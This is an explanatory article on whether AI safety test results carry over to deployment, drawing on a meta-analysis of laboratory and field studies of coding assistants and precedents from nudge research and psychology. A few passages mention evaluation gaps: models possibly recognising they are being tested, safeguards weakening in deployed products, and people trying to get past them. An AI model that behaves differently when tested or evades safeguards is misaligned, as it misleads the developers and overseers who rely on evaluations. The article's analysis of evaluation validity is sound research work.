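# Do AI safety test results hold in deployment? A comparison with laboratory and field studies of coding assistants

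## What are the laboratory and the field when an AI system is studied?

AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, use a large language model to write, complete or explain code. Researchers have measured how much these assistants help programmers in controlled experiments, companies and open-source projects, with differing results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined the available studies and found a large gain in the laboratory but little measurable gain in companies or open source. The outcomes were the time programmers took, the code they contributed and, for students, exam marks. The studies did not measure safety behaviour, so the finding does not directly show anything about the safety of AI systems.

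Safety testing, however, relies on the same inference from a test to ordinary use. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour before release. Paskov, Wei and colleagues note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. Yet according to the OECD.AI article *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, explains that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

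In a laboratory setting, the researcher chooses the tasks, the conditions and usually the participants or the prompts. In a field setting, people choose their own tasks in ordinary work or use, and the researcher mostly observes. The distinction doesn't depend on location, so a company that sends its model ten thousand prepared questions is running a laboratory study, as is a researcher who sets volunteers a programming exercise to do at home. A study in either setting may or may not be randomised. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and a firm can do this with its own staff during their normal work. Of the fourteen productivity studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, ten were RCTs but only seven took place in a laboratory setting.

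### External validity

External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and conditions other than those studied. If an assistant halves the time students need for a one-hour exercise, for example, it may or may not halve the time an experienced engineer needs to repair ten-year-old software. Internal validity is whether the assistant, and not some other difference between the groups, caused the students' time saving.

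*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the usual threats to external validity. Researchers recruit whoever is easy to recruit and set short, artificial tasks, and the AI system changes soon after the study ends. The paper recommends that each study name the population, task, organisation and AI system for which its result is meant to hold.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of this kind, or were running them, and found that the designs closest to long-term real use are also the easiest to spoil. Coworkers tell each other what they have learned, the provider updates the model halfway through, and people in the comparison group use a chatbot anyway. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who do not receive the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere. If the comparison group uses AI, the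 two groups look more alike and the measured effect shrinks, even though the tool helps as much as before. A smaller effect in the field can therefore mean that the tool helps less there, or that the field study measured the help badly.

When a test has no human participants, the relevant population is the set of inputs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes external validity as a connection between the setting of the evaluation and the setting of use, which can fail when the inputs change. This connection is hard to establish for chatbots because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's goal. Future conversations may differ from stored ones, so the tester has to argue that they will be similar. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026),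 a review of safety evaluations, offers criteria for judging that argument. The criteria are whether the testers tried several models under realistic conditions, whether their prompts drew out the model's ability without inflating or suppressing it, and whether they checked that the model's recognition of the test had not changed the result.

### How researchers measure and combine effects

One study of programmers may record minutes and another code contributions per week. To put them on one scale, researchers divide the difference between the two group means by the spread of individual results. Hedges' g is the version that Maier and colleagues used. For two independent groups the formula is:

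g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

SD = √{ [(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1]

M₁ and M₂ are the mean results with and without the tool, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, and SD the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's mean. J is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate the ratio. Suppose 20 programmers with an assistant finish in 80 minutes on average, 20 without it need 100, and the pooled standard deviation is 40. The saving of 20 minutes is half a standard deviation, J is 0.98, and g is 0.49. (For times, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g means faster work.)

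The denominator can make comparisons between laboratory and field misleading. Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical research, warns in its handbook that two trials with the same true difference in means will yield different standardised effects if one trial's participants vary more than the other's. Trials under everyday conditions may well include a wider range of people. If the assistant in the example saves the same 20 minutes at a company where the standard deviation is 80, g halves to about 0.25.

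A meta-analysis combines such results into a weighted average. The simplest form assumes that all studies share one true effect and weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty of that study's estimate. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies, estimates the variance of those true effects, τ², and weights each study by 1/(SE² + τ²). If a large study has a standard error of 0.1 and a small one has 0.3, the large study counts nine times as much under the single-effect assumption. In a random-effects analysis with a τ of 0.4, it counts only about one and a half times as much, because even a very precise study describes just one setting among many. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) points out that if small studies exaggerate the effect, random-effects weighting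 gives their exaggeration more influence.

They also warn against reading the pooled number as the effect to expect everywhere. It is the average of a range of true effects, and its confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about that average. With an average g of 0.3 and a τ of 0.4, about 95% of the true effects would lie between −0.5 and 1.1. A tool with that average gain could therefore still slow people down in some workplaces.

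A moderator is a study characteristic that researchers test as an explanation of why results differ. For example, they might treat setting as a moderator and test whether laboratory studies report larger gains than company studies. But nobody randomly assigns studies to settings, so the studies may also differ in other ways. If the laboratory studies happened to recruit students and the company studies recruited experienced staff, an effect of experience would look like an effect of setting. In a medical example from Deeks and colleagues, the success of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia may seem to depend on the age of the sibling who donates. It probably depends on the patient's age, which tends to be close to the sibling's.

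### Four quantities that can change after release

In studies of coding assistants, Hedges' g is the size of an effect on people. Much of AI safety testing measures something else, and whether a change between testing and use is welcome or alarming can depend on the quantity measured.

| Quantity | Laboratory | Field | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on human performance | People do a set task with or without the model | People do their own work with or without the model | A useful gain shrinks, or a harmful one grows |
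| Capability of the model | The model attempts prepared tasks with the tools and budget that testers allow | Users supply their own tools, time and money | The model can do more harm than the test indicated |
| Rate of a misbehaviour | The model answers prompts that testers chose, often for their difficulty | The model answers ordinary users | The misbehaviour is more common than developers forecast |
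| Effect of a safety measure | Testers attack the model with and without the safeguard | The safeguard faces real users and attackers in the finished product | The safeguard prevents less harm than it did in the test |

Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A smaller uplift in the field than in the laboratory can be bad or good, depending on the task. It is bad for a company that buys coding assistants, but if the task is planning a biological attack, it is good for everyone except the attacker. Organizations also use the term differently, which makes studies hard to compare. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful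 tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no people.

Laboratory tests can easily underestimate a model's capability, meaning what it can do. The result depends on elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out the model's ability) and on how long they let it work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising with the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, up to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the score. Testers who stop earlier will therefore report less capability than a patient attacker could obtain. The smaller coding gains in the field are no reason to think that tests overstate capability, because the other demands on a programmer's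 day do not limit what the model can do for someone else.

Researchers often express a model's tendency to misbehave as prevalence, the number of cases per 100,000 responses in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains that test rates seldom match field rates because developers select test prompts that are difficult, severe or likely to provoke a failure. A model could fail on 20% of such prompts and on 2 in 100,000 ordinary ones, and both figures could be correct. The drop comes from the choice of prompts and is not evidence that the test rate was exaggerated. Developers need to know whether the test predicts the rate in real use, or at least whether that rate will rise or fall with the next model.

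With safeguards, unlike dangerous capabilities, the danger is a smaller effect in the field than in the laboratory. Testers often use a model through a programming interface, while the public uses a finished product with web search and other features. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the mode of access and the availability of search both affect what a model produces, and argues that evaluators should check whether safety mechanisms hold in the deployed system. Even a safeguard that works equally well in both settings can allow serious failures if enough people try to get past it.

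### Testing a model and testing the people who use it

A productivity study compares people who have the AI with people who do not. Most safety tests contain no such comparison. They examine isolated prompts and responses, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes, and leave out the user, the interface and the purpose of the conversation. When people take part, they usually act as judges. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of Google, which asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The test did not measure whether the answers would enable a person to do anything new. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output, involves more interaction, but Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate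 a causal effect.

The distinction matters because a model's score is a poor substitute for the score of a person using it. *ChatBench* (2025) put the same questions to AI models alone and to users working with them. The conclusions changed significantly between the two conditions, across subject areas and models. A test of the model alone misses mistakes a user can make, such as leaving out half the question or distrusting a correct answer.

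Uplift studies are the part of safety testing that uses the same design as productivity trials, and Paskov and colleagues place trials on biological threats and trials on developer productivity in the same class. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of the biological trials, including one in which researchers randomised 15 red-team cells to work with a language model and the web or with the web alone. A coding experiment could use the same design, with developers instead of cells and a programming task instead of a biological one. Persuasion experiments also use this design when they assign some people to talk with an AI system and others to a comparison condition, then compare what the two groups believe or do.

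The coding evidence is a close analogy only for these two kinds of study, which have human participants. The things that might reduce a programmer's gain from an assistant at work, such as unfamiliar tasks, little practice with the tool or colleagues who must approve the result, have counterparts for someone planning an attack or forming a political opinion. The analogy is still imperfect, because researchers cannot recruit real attackers and instead study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. A test of the model alone has no participant whose skill or workload could change, so any gap between test and use must come from the prompts, the tools and budget, the surrounding product, or the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

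Researchers rarely follow one system through all these forms of testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to do so in a pilot with three levels of testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines these as model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot covered three scenarios, including a meal planner and a task about television spoilers. Because the evaluation fixed the scenarios in advance, even its field testers worked in conditions between a laboratory setting and ordinary use.

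## How much smaller are coding gains in the field, and how solid is that finding?

Maier and colleagues estimate that AI coding assistants bring an average gain of g = 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Programmers probably gain less in the field, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Some of it may arise because researchers measured productivity differently in each setting.

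### How the reviewers chose the studies

The team registered its protocol in December 2025 and searched four databases of papers and preprints for English-language work published since 2019. The search returned 10,115 records, of which 1,690 were duplicates. The first author screened the titles and abstracts of the other 8,425 and excluded 8,204 as irrelevant. The team could not obtain 17 of the remaining 221 reports and rejected another 187, mostly because of their study design. That left 17 studies, and citations to and from them led to six more. Fourteen of the 23 studies measured productivity, and the other nine measured only what students had learned.

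Only one person screened the studies, which makes mistakes more likely than having two people screen independently. The team also excluded 29 otherwise eligible studies because they reported too few statistics to calculate an effect size. It asked their authors for the missing figures, but none supplied what was needed. Nobody knows whether those studies would have raised or lowered the average.

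A study qualified only if it compared people working with and without the AI and measured the result objectively. This excludes studies that only asked developers whether they felt more productive, which tend to report more positive results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants. Among the productivity results it classified, 71% of those based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of the objective ones.

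The 14 productivity studies cover 3,535 participants and 6,355 repositories (online storage for a software project's code and its history). They yield 16 effect sizes because two studies contributed two each. When a study measured several outcomes, Maier and colleagues picked one. They preferred the number of commits (sets of changes a developer saves to the repository) and avoided lines of code where they could, because an AI tool can pad a program with comments and redundant code.

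### The spread around the average

Across all 16 estimates, the pooled gain is g = 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The variance of the true effects between studies, τ², is about 0.22, and the standard error of the average is 0.13. These two figures give an approximate 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably lie:

0.33 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) ≈ 0.33 ± 0.95

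The prediction interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.3, so the next study could plausibly find a very large gain or a substantial loss. With only 16 estimates, τ² is uncertain, and a stricter calculation would give a somewhat wider interval. Maier and colleagues describe their confidence intervals as the expected range of true effects, but the prediction interval gives that range.

The reviewers tested six study characteristics as moderators, and only setting was significantly associated with the size of the gain (p = 0.005). It accounted for about 36% of the variance between studies. The table shows the average gain in each setting and two other features that matter.

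| Setting | Estimates | Average g | Outcome | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Time: 7 | Higher: 7 |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | Commits: 2; lines of code: 1; time: 1 | Higher: 2; lower: 2 |
| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | Commits: 4; time: 1 | Higher: 1; lower: 4 |

The company average of 0.19 does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.448), but it is too imprecise to show that there is no gain in companies. A p-value of 0.448 means that the estimate lies 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.19 / 0.76 = 0.25. The 95% confidence interval is 0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or about −0.30 to 0.68. The company studies are therefore compatible with a moderate loss, no effect, or a gain almost as large as the one in the laboratory.

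The same reasoning applies to the 0.54 gap between laboratory and company studies. The laboratory average has a p-value below 0.001, so its standard error can be at most 0.22. Combined with the standard error of 0.25 for companies, this gives the gap a margin of error between 0.49 and 0.65. Four company estimates are barely enough to show that the gap exists. The test for setting compares all three groups at once, and its result is probably significant mainly because of the open-source projects, where the average gain is almost exactly zero.

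After accounting for setting, about 64% of the variance between studies remains (τ² ≈ 0.14). For a new study in a company, the approximate prediction interval is 0.19 ± 1.96 × √(0.14 + 0.25²), or −0.7 to 1.1. Knowing that a study took place in a company therefore helps little in predicting its result.

### What else differs between the laboratory and the field studies

All seven laboratory studies in the table measured how long people took to finish a task, while seven of the nine field estimates use commits or lines of code. An apparent effect of setting could therefore be an effect of the outcome measured. For example, a developer who finishes a task in half the time and then helps a colleague has saved time without making any extra commits.

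Wittig and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the papers they reviewed, results about time were almost all positive, whether researchers timed the developers or asked them. The main exceptions were measures of how long a proposed change waits before someone approves or merges it. Results about code quality were more mixed. If studies that measure time usually find a gain, a set of laboratory studies that all measure time will show gains partly for that reason. Only two field estimates in the meta-analysis measure time, too few to settle the question, and one comes from a trial in which developers became slower.

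The other half of the meta-analysis, on learning, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Students who had learned programming with AI did much better than the comparison group in studies that allowed AI in the final exam (g = 0.76), but no better in studies that banned it (g = −0.06). That difference is larger than the gap between laboratory and open-source results.

Risk of bias also varies with setting. Two raters independently judged each estimate using standard questionnaires, which ask, for example, whether participants stuck to their assigned condition and whether data were missing. They rated all seven laboratory estimates high-risk, and all six lower-risk estimates come from the field. Five of the laboratory studies were crossover trials, in which each participant works both with and without the tool. What participants learn in the first round can help them in the second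 and distort the comparison, and the raters found that several studies had not dealt with this. Almost none of the studies had registered a plan in advance.

The lower-risk estimates average g = 0.08 and the higher-risk ones 0.50. Maier and colleagues treat the finding as robust because this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.089). However, with six estimates in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the observed difference of 0.42 is large. Relying only on the lower-risk studies would lead to the conclusion that coding assistants hardly help, but it would also exclude every laboratory study.

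A rough calculation suggests that risk of bias isn't the whole explanation. The ten higher-risk estimates average 0.50, and the seven laboratory estimates among them average 0.73. If all ten count about equally, the other three, which come from the field, must average close to zero. Field estimates therefore seem to be small whether their risk of bias was rated higher or lower. But three estimates from two studies are little evidence, and those studies may have different problems from the laboratory experiments.

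The ratings also do not form a single scale, because the raters used one questionnaire for randomised studies and another for non-randomised ones. Four of the six lower-risk estimates come from non-randomised studies rated "moderate". On that questionnaire, "moderate" means that the study is sound for its type, not that it equals a good randomised trial. A randomised experiment rated high-risk may still provide better evidence of cause and effect than an observational study rated moderate.

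The field and laboratory studies also differed in participants' experience. The reviewers classed developers as experienced if they worked in an organisation or contributed to open source, so no field study could count as a study of students. The laboratory studies mostly involved students or mixed groups. Experience was not a significant moderator (p = 0.138), but it overlaps so much with setting that their effects are very hard to separate with these data.

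A regression with several moderators could in principle separate the effects of setting, outcome and study quality, but Maier and colleagues tested one moderator at a time because 16 estimates are too few for anything more complicated. More estimates of the same kind would not help. Researchers would need laboratory experiments that count commits, or more field studies that time people on comparable tasks, to separate setting from outcome. They would also need laboratory experiments with a low risk of bias to separate setting from study quality.

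When the reviewers added the studies in chronological order, the average settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as the models improved. They suggest that model ability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. But the first laboratory study in the set dates from 2022, and all the field studies appeared in 2024 or 2025. If newer models brought larger gains, the smaller gains found in field studies could have hidden the increase. Of the nine studies that name the underlying model, seven used GPT-3 or a close relative, which is far behind the models that programmers use in late 2026. The averages describe early coding assistants and may not apply to current ones.

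### How one percentage gain becomes two effect sizes

Hedges' g divides a gain by the spread of individual results, and that spread depends heavily on what researchers measure, as two invented examples show.

In a laboratory experiment, programmers without the tool need 100 minutes for a task, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The tool saves 25% of the time:

g ≈ 25 / 40 ≈ 0.63

At a company, developers without the tool complete an average of one pull request a week. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters the code.) Some weeks bring none and others several, so the standard deviation is 2. The tool raises output by 25%:

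g ≈ 0.25 / 2 = 0.125

Each tool improves its measure of productivity by a quarter, yet the first effect size is five times the second. Someone who needs 25% less time can do a third more work, which would raise the company effect size to 0.17, still little more than a quarter of the laboratory one. A gap as wide as that between 0.73 and 0.19 could therefore arise even if the assistants helped about as much in both settings.

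Laboratory studies can avoid some of this problem because everyone does the same task under the same conditions. In the field, people have different jobs and uneven weeks, and projects range from one person's hobby to software with thousands of contributors. The way g was calculated for some field studies adds to the imbalance. These studies compare each project with its own past, which removes the permanent differences between projects from the estimated gain. When the original papers did not report suitable standard deviations, Maier and colleagues divided the gain by the standard deviation across all projects and periods, which still includes those differences. They note that this makes g conservative, meaning smaller than it would otherwise be.

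Suppose, in another invented case, that each project's monthly commits vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 2, and that the projects' averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10. The tool adds one commit a month. Dividing this gain by the standard deviation within a project gives a g of 1 / 2 = 0.5, while dividing the same gain by the total standard deviation gives 1 / √(2² + 10²), or about 0.1.

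Standardisation cannot turn a loss into a gain or explain an average that is truly zero, so the open-source average of 0.01 still suggests that many projects saw little benefit. But gains in some projects and losses in others can also average to zero, and dividing by a large standard deviation brings both closer to zero.

A comparison in percentages would avoid the problem. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, made such a comparison for a wider range of work, including customer support, writing and office tasks as well as coding. They gathered 1,161 estimates from 41 studies, converted each to a percentage change and found an average gain of about 17%. The gain was almost the same in experiments and quasi-experiments (studies that use an event such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT), with a difference of about one percentage point and a standard error of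 seven. But with a standardised measure based on correlations, they found some evidence of a stronger effect in the experiments.

We would expect this pattern if standardising exaggerated the differences between types of study. The evidence is only indirect, because they count any study that randomly gives people access to an AI tool as an experiment. Many such experiments take place in companies, so the comparison does not separate laboratory studies from field studies. With a standard error of seven points, there could also be a real difference in percentages.

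Wittig and colleagues went further and declined to pool the results at all, calling a statistical meta-analysis "currently infeasible". They counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical paper used about five. Studies reported even task time in seconds, as percentages and as questionnaire scores, for whole tasks and for parts of them. Wittig and colleagues thought most such results could be compared only by direction. They also listed 44 factors that might distort the productivity results, such as experience and task complexity, but the typical paper discussed just one. Their review left out studies that involved only students, so it doesn't cover quite the same evidence as the meta-analysis. Still, it is a good reason to trust the direction of the difference between laboratory and field more than its size.

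### Access to a tool is not the same as using it

In a laboratory experiment, people typically do a short task with the tool open. In a company, researchers usually assign access to some developers, for example by giving them a licence, and compare them with the developers who did not get it. Developers who never open the tool still count in the group with access. Maier and colleagues note that many of the studies did not check actual use, so their results describe the effect of being assigned the tool.

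If a licence affects only the people who use the tool because of it, the relationship is simple:

effect of access = effect of use × (share of users with a licence − share of users without one)

Suppose using the tool raises productivity by 20%. If 60% of developers with a licence use it, and 10% of those without one use an AI assistant anyway, then having a licence raises average productivity by 20% × (0.6 − 0.1) = 10%, half the effect of using the tool.

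Dilution can be worse in open source, where researchers often see only the project and not the tools each contributor uses. Coupé and Wu describe one study that relied on GitHub Copilot supporting Python but not R. Such a comparison counts every project in the supported language as having the assistant, even if few of its contributors had turned it on. If few did, the effect of using the assistant could be several times the measured effect.

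If researchers know what share of each group used the tool, they can divide the measured effect of having access by the difference between those shares. This gives the effect on people who used the tool because they had access. In the invented example, 10% / 0.5 gives back the 20%. The method works only if one person's access doesn't affect anyone else. That may not be true in a team, where one person's faster work can mean more code for a colleague to review.

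Which of the two effects matters depends on the decision. A company considering licences for its whole staff needs the effect of access, since it will pay for unused licences too. A safety tester worried about an attacker with a strong reason to use the model needs the effect of use, since a field estimate diluted by non-users would understate the risk.

### Missing studies and extreme results

If researchers tend to publish only the experiments in which an assistant helped, the published average will be too high. This bias is largest for small studies. With 20 people in each of two groups, an effect reaches statistical significance only if g is at least about 0.64. A collection of small experiments that all reached significance would therefore show a large average gain even if the true gain were modest. Large field studies can detect much smaller effects, so getting a publishable result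 depends less on chance. Selective publication could thus create a gap between laboratory and field results.

Using Egger's test, Maier and colleagues found a strong tendency for less precise studies to report larger effects (p < 0.001). They then applied trim-and-fill, which estimates how many missing studies would explain a lopsided pattern and adds hypothetical ones to balance it. The method added none, and they conclude that the imbalance could come from real differences between the studies instead of suppressed results.

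The lopsided pattern could appear even if researchers had published everything, because the small laboratory experiments may have large true effects and the big field studies small ones. Publication bias fits the evidence equally well, and trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects vary as much as they do here. A test within the laboratory group alone could have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but that group has only seven estimates, and Cochrane's guidance recommends at least ten for such a test.

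Coupé and Wu had a similar problem with their larger collection. One standard correction for publication bias cut their average gain from 16.7% to 7.4%, and another standard correction left it at 16.7%. They also found that 20 of the papers give a percentage gain in the abstract, and these gains average about 33%. The median of all the estimates was 14.7%, so readers who rely on the abstracts will think the evidence shows larger gains than it does.

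Maier and colleagues recalculated the average 16 times, leaving out a different estimate each time. It stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 and remained statistically significant, so the overall gain does not depend on any single result. A 2024 experiment by Weber and colleagues and a 2023 experiment with novices by Kazemitabaar and colleagues had far more influence on the average than the other studies. Both were laboratory studies that found unusually large gains and received a high-risk rating.

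These checks concern the overall average, but the two studies have more effect on the laboratory average, which comes from only seven studies. If all the estimates count about equally, the fall from 0.33 to 0.24 implies that the more influential study has a g of roughly 1.7. If the other is similar, the remaining five laboratory studies average only 0.3 to 0.4, about half the published average of 0.73. They would still show a larger gain than the field studies, but the gap between laboratory and companies would shrink from 0.54 to less than 0.25, well within the margin of error.

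### How far effects shrink in other sciences

In behavioural economics, nudges are an unusually well-documented case of an intervention whose effect looked smaller in practice than in published research. A nudge is a small change in how people receive information or choices, without any ban or significant financial incentive. For example, US service members received a simpler, more personal email about rejoining a savings plan. Several governments have set up "nudge units" to test such ideas on a large scale. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial that two of the largest American units had run, and compared 126 of them with 26 trials from academic journals.

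In the academic trials, nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, about a sixth as much. Both sets are randomised trials, so this compares academic research with government practice rather than strictly laboratory with field. The government trials were also much larger. Their median nudge went to 10,006 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points, while the median academic nudge went to 484, enough to detect about 6.3 points.

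Because the nudge units kept records of every trial, DellaVigna and Linos could compare the journals with a complete set of results. In the journals, results just above the usual threshold for statistical significance were more than four times as common as results just below it. They estimated that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published, and that without this selection the academic average would have been 3.9 points. Selective publication would then account for 60 to 70% of the gap. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges, since academics more often met people in person or changed how the choices were laid out, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

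The division is imprecise. The estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the corrected academic average could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than 7 points. The conclusion also changed from the earlier working paper of the same title, in which DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found that publication bias, made worse by small samples, could explain the entire gap.

Coding assistants have no archive comparable to the nudge units' records, so nobody can run the same check. The precedent shows that the selection of results can produce most of a sixfold difference between published experiments and practice, though it doesn't prove that selection explains two thirds of the coding gap. Experts had not fully allowed for selection in the nudge research. When DellaVigna and Linos asked them to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median academic said 4 points,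 while the median practitioner came much closer with 1.95.

Later work on the nudge gap also points to the choice of outcome. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) found that effects tend to be smaller when researchers define the outcome broadly, because a broad measure picks up substitution. If a reminder leads people to get vaccinated at one clinic instead of elsewhere, the effect looks large in that clinic's records but small in a count of all vaccinations. Similarly, the time needed for one programming task is a narrower outcome than a developer's total output over several months. The paper also found smaller effects among people with little initial motivation. Volunteers for an experiment with an AI tool may well be more motivated than the average employee who receives a licence.

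In psychology, *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation between the two was 0.71, so topics with larger effects in the laboratory generally had larger effects in the field. The average effect was r = 0.17 in both settings, where r measures the size of an effect as the correlation between a cause and an outcome. Laboratory effects therefore do not generally shrink in the field. But the difference between laboratory and field varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect. In 30 of 215 cases, the effect had the opposite sign in the field.

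Laboratory and field results matched more closely in some subjects than in others. In industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the correlation was 0.89 and only 2 of 71 effects changed sign. In social psychology it was 0.53, and 21 of 80 changed sign. Mitchell suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* that this is because researchers who study work often try to reproduce the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts and feelings by different means. Small effects were also less dependable, with 23% of small laboratory effects changing sign in the field, compared with 6% of medium ones and 3% of large ones.

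Coding experiments are studies of work, and laboratory results about work may be less reliable than Mitchell's comparison suggested. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* later examined 203 pairs of laboratory and field effects, all work-related, and found an average of r = 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The correlation between the rankings was 0.61, well below Mitchell's 0.89. Laboratory and field results agreed best when the laboratory study observed a relationship without trying to change anything, but a trial of a coding assistant introduces a change.

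These averages give a rough benchmark for the coding results. For two groups of equal size, a g of 0.73 corresponds to an r of about 0.34. If coding gains shrank by the same proportion as the average work-related effect, r would fall to about 0.19 in the field, or a g of about 0.4. The company and open-source averages are both lower, but 0.4 is within the company studies' confidence interval of −0.30 to 0.68. Those studies therefore cannot show that coding gains shrink more than other effects do between the laboratory and the workplace.

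## What in real work reduces the gain from coding tools?

An AI coding assistant saves the most time on a small, self-contained task in code the programmer has never seen. It saves less, and can even make the work take longer, when the programmer knows the code well or when writing code is not the slow part of the job. Individual studies show this better than pooled averages do, because they report changes in time or output directly instead of converting them into standard deviations.

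### Four studies in their own units

The largest of the well-known gains comes from an experiment in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Nobody examined the quality of the code beyond the tests.

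Google's engineers saved much less time on a harder task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in the summer of 2024 in which 96 of them were given an unfinished change that covered ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that logs messages, then update the tests and build files to match. Those who could use three of Google's internal AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjustment for seniority and coding habits, the estimated time saving was 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% saving to a 3% loss.

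Both of these were laboratory studies, because the researchers chose the task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company instead gave randomly chosen developers an assistant for their ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines these three experiments, which included 4,867 developers. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

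The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. The 246 tasks were randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was prohibited.

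Percentages of time and of output are not directly comparable, so the last column of the table converts all four results into work per hour. For the company experiments, the conversion assumes that working hours stayed the same.

| Study | Work | Reported result | Change in work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One set task, new code | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| Paradis and colleagues | One set task, unfamiliar company code | 21% less time | +27% |
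| Cui and colleagues | Developers' ordinary work in companies | 26% more tasks | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks, very familiar code | 19% more time | −16% |

Google's laboratory study and the company field experiments produced almost identical estimates, though both are imprecise. The gaps between the two laboratory studies and between the two field studies are far larger, so something other than the setting must explain much of the variation.

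All four studies tested tools that are now outdated. The assistants in the first three mostly suggested or edited pieces of code while the programmer worked. METR's developers could also use an early agent, a program that searches files, edits them and runs commands by itself, but it ran on models that programmers have long since replaced. The studies are more useful for explaining why gains differ than for estimating what current tools can do.

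### Knowing the code and meeting its standards

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to look for causes of the slowdown, and found evidence for five of 21 possible causes. One was the developers' familiarity with the work. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A developer who already knows which lines to change may take longer to explain the task to a model and check its answer than to make the change.

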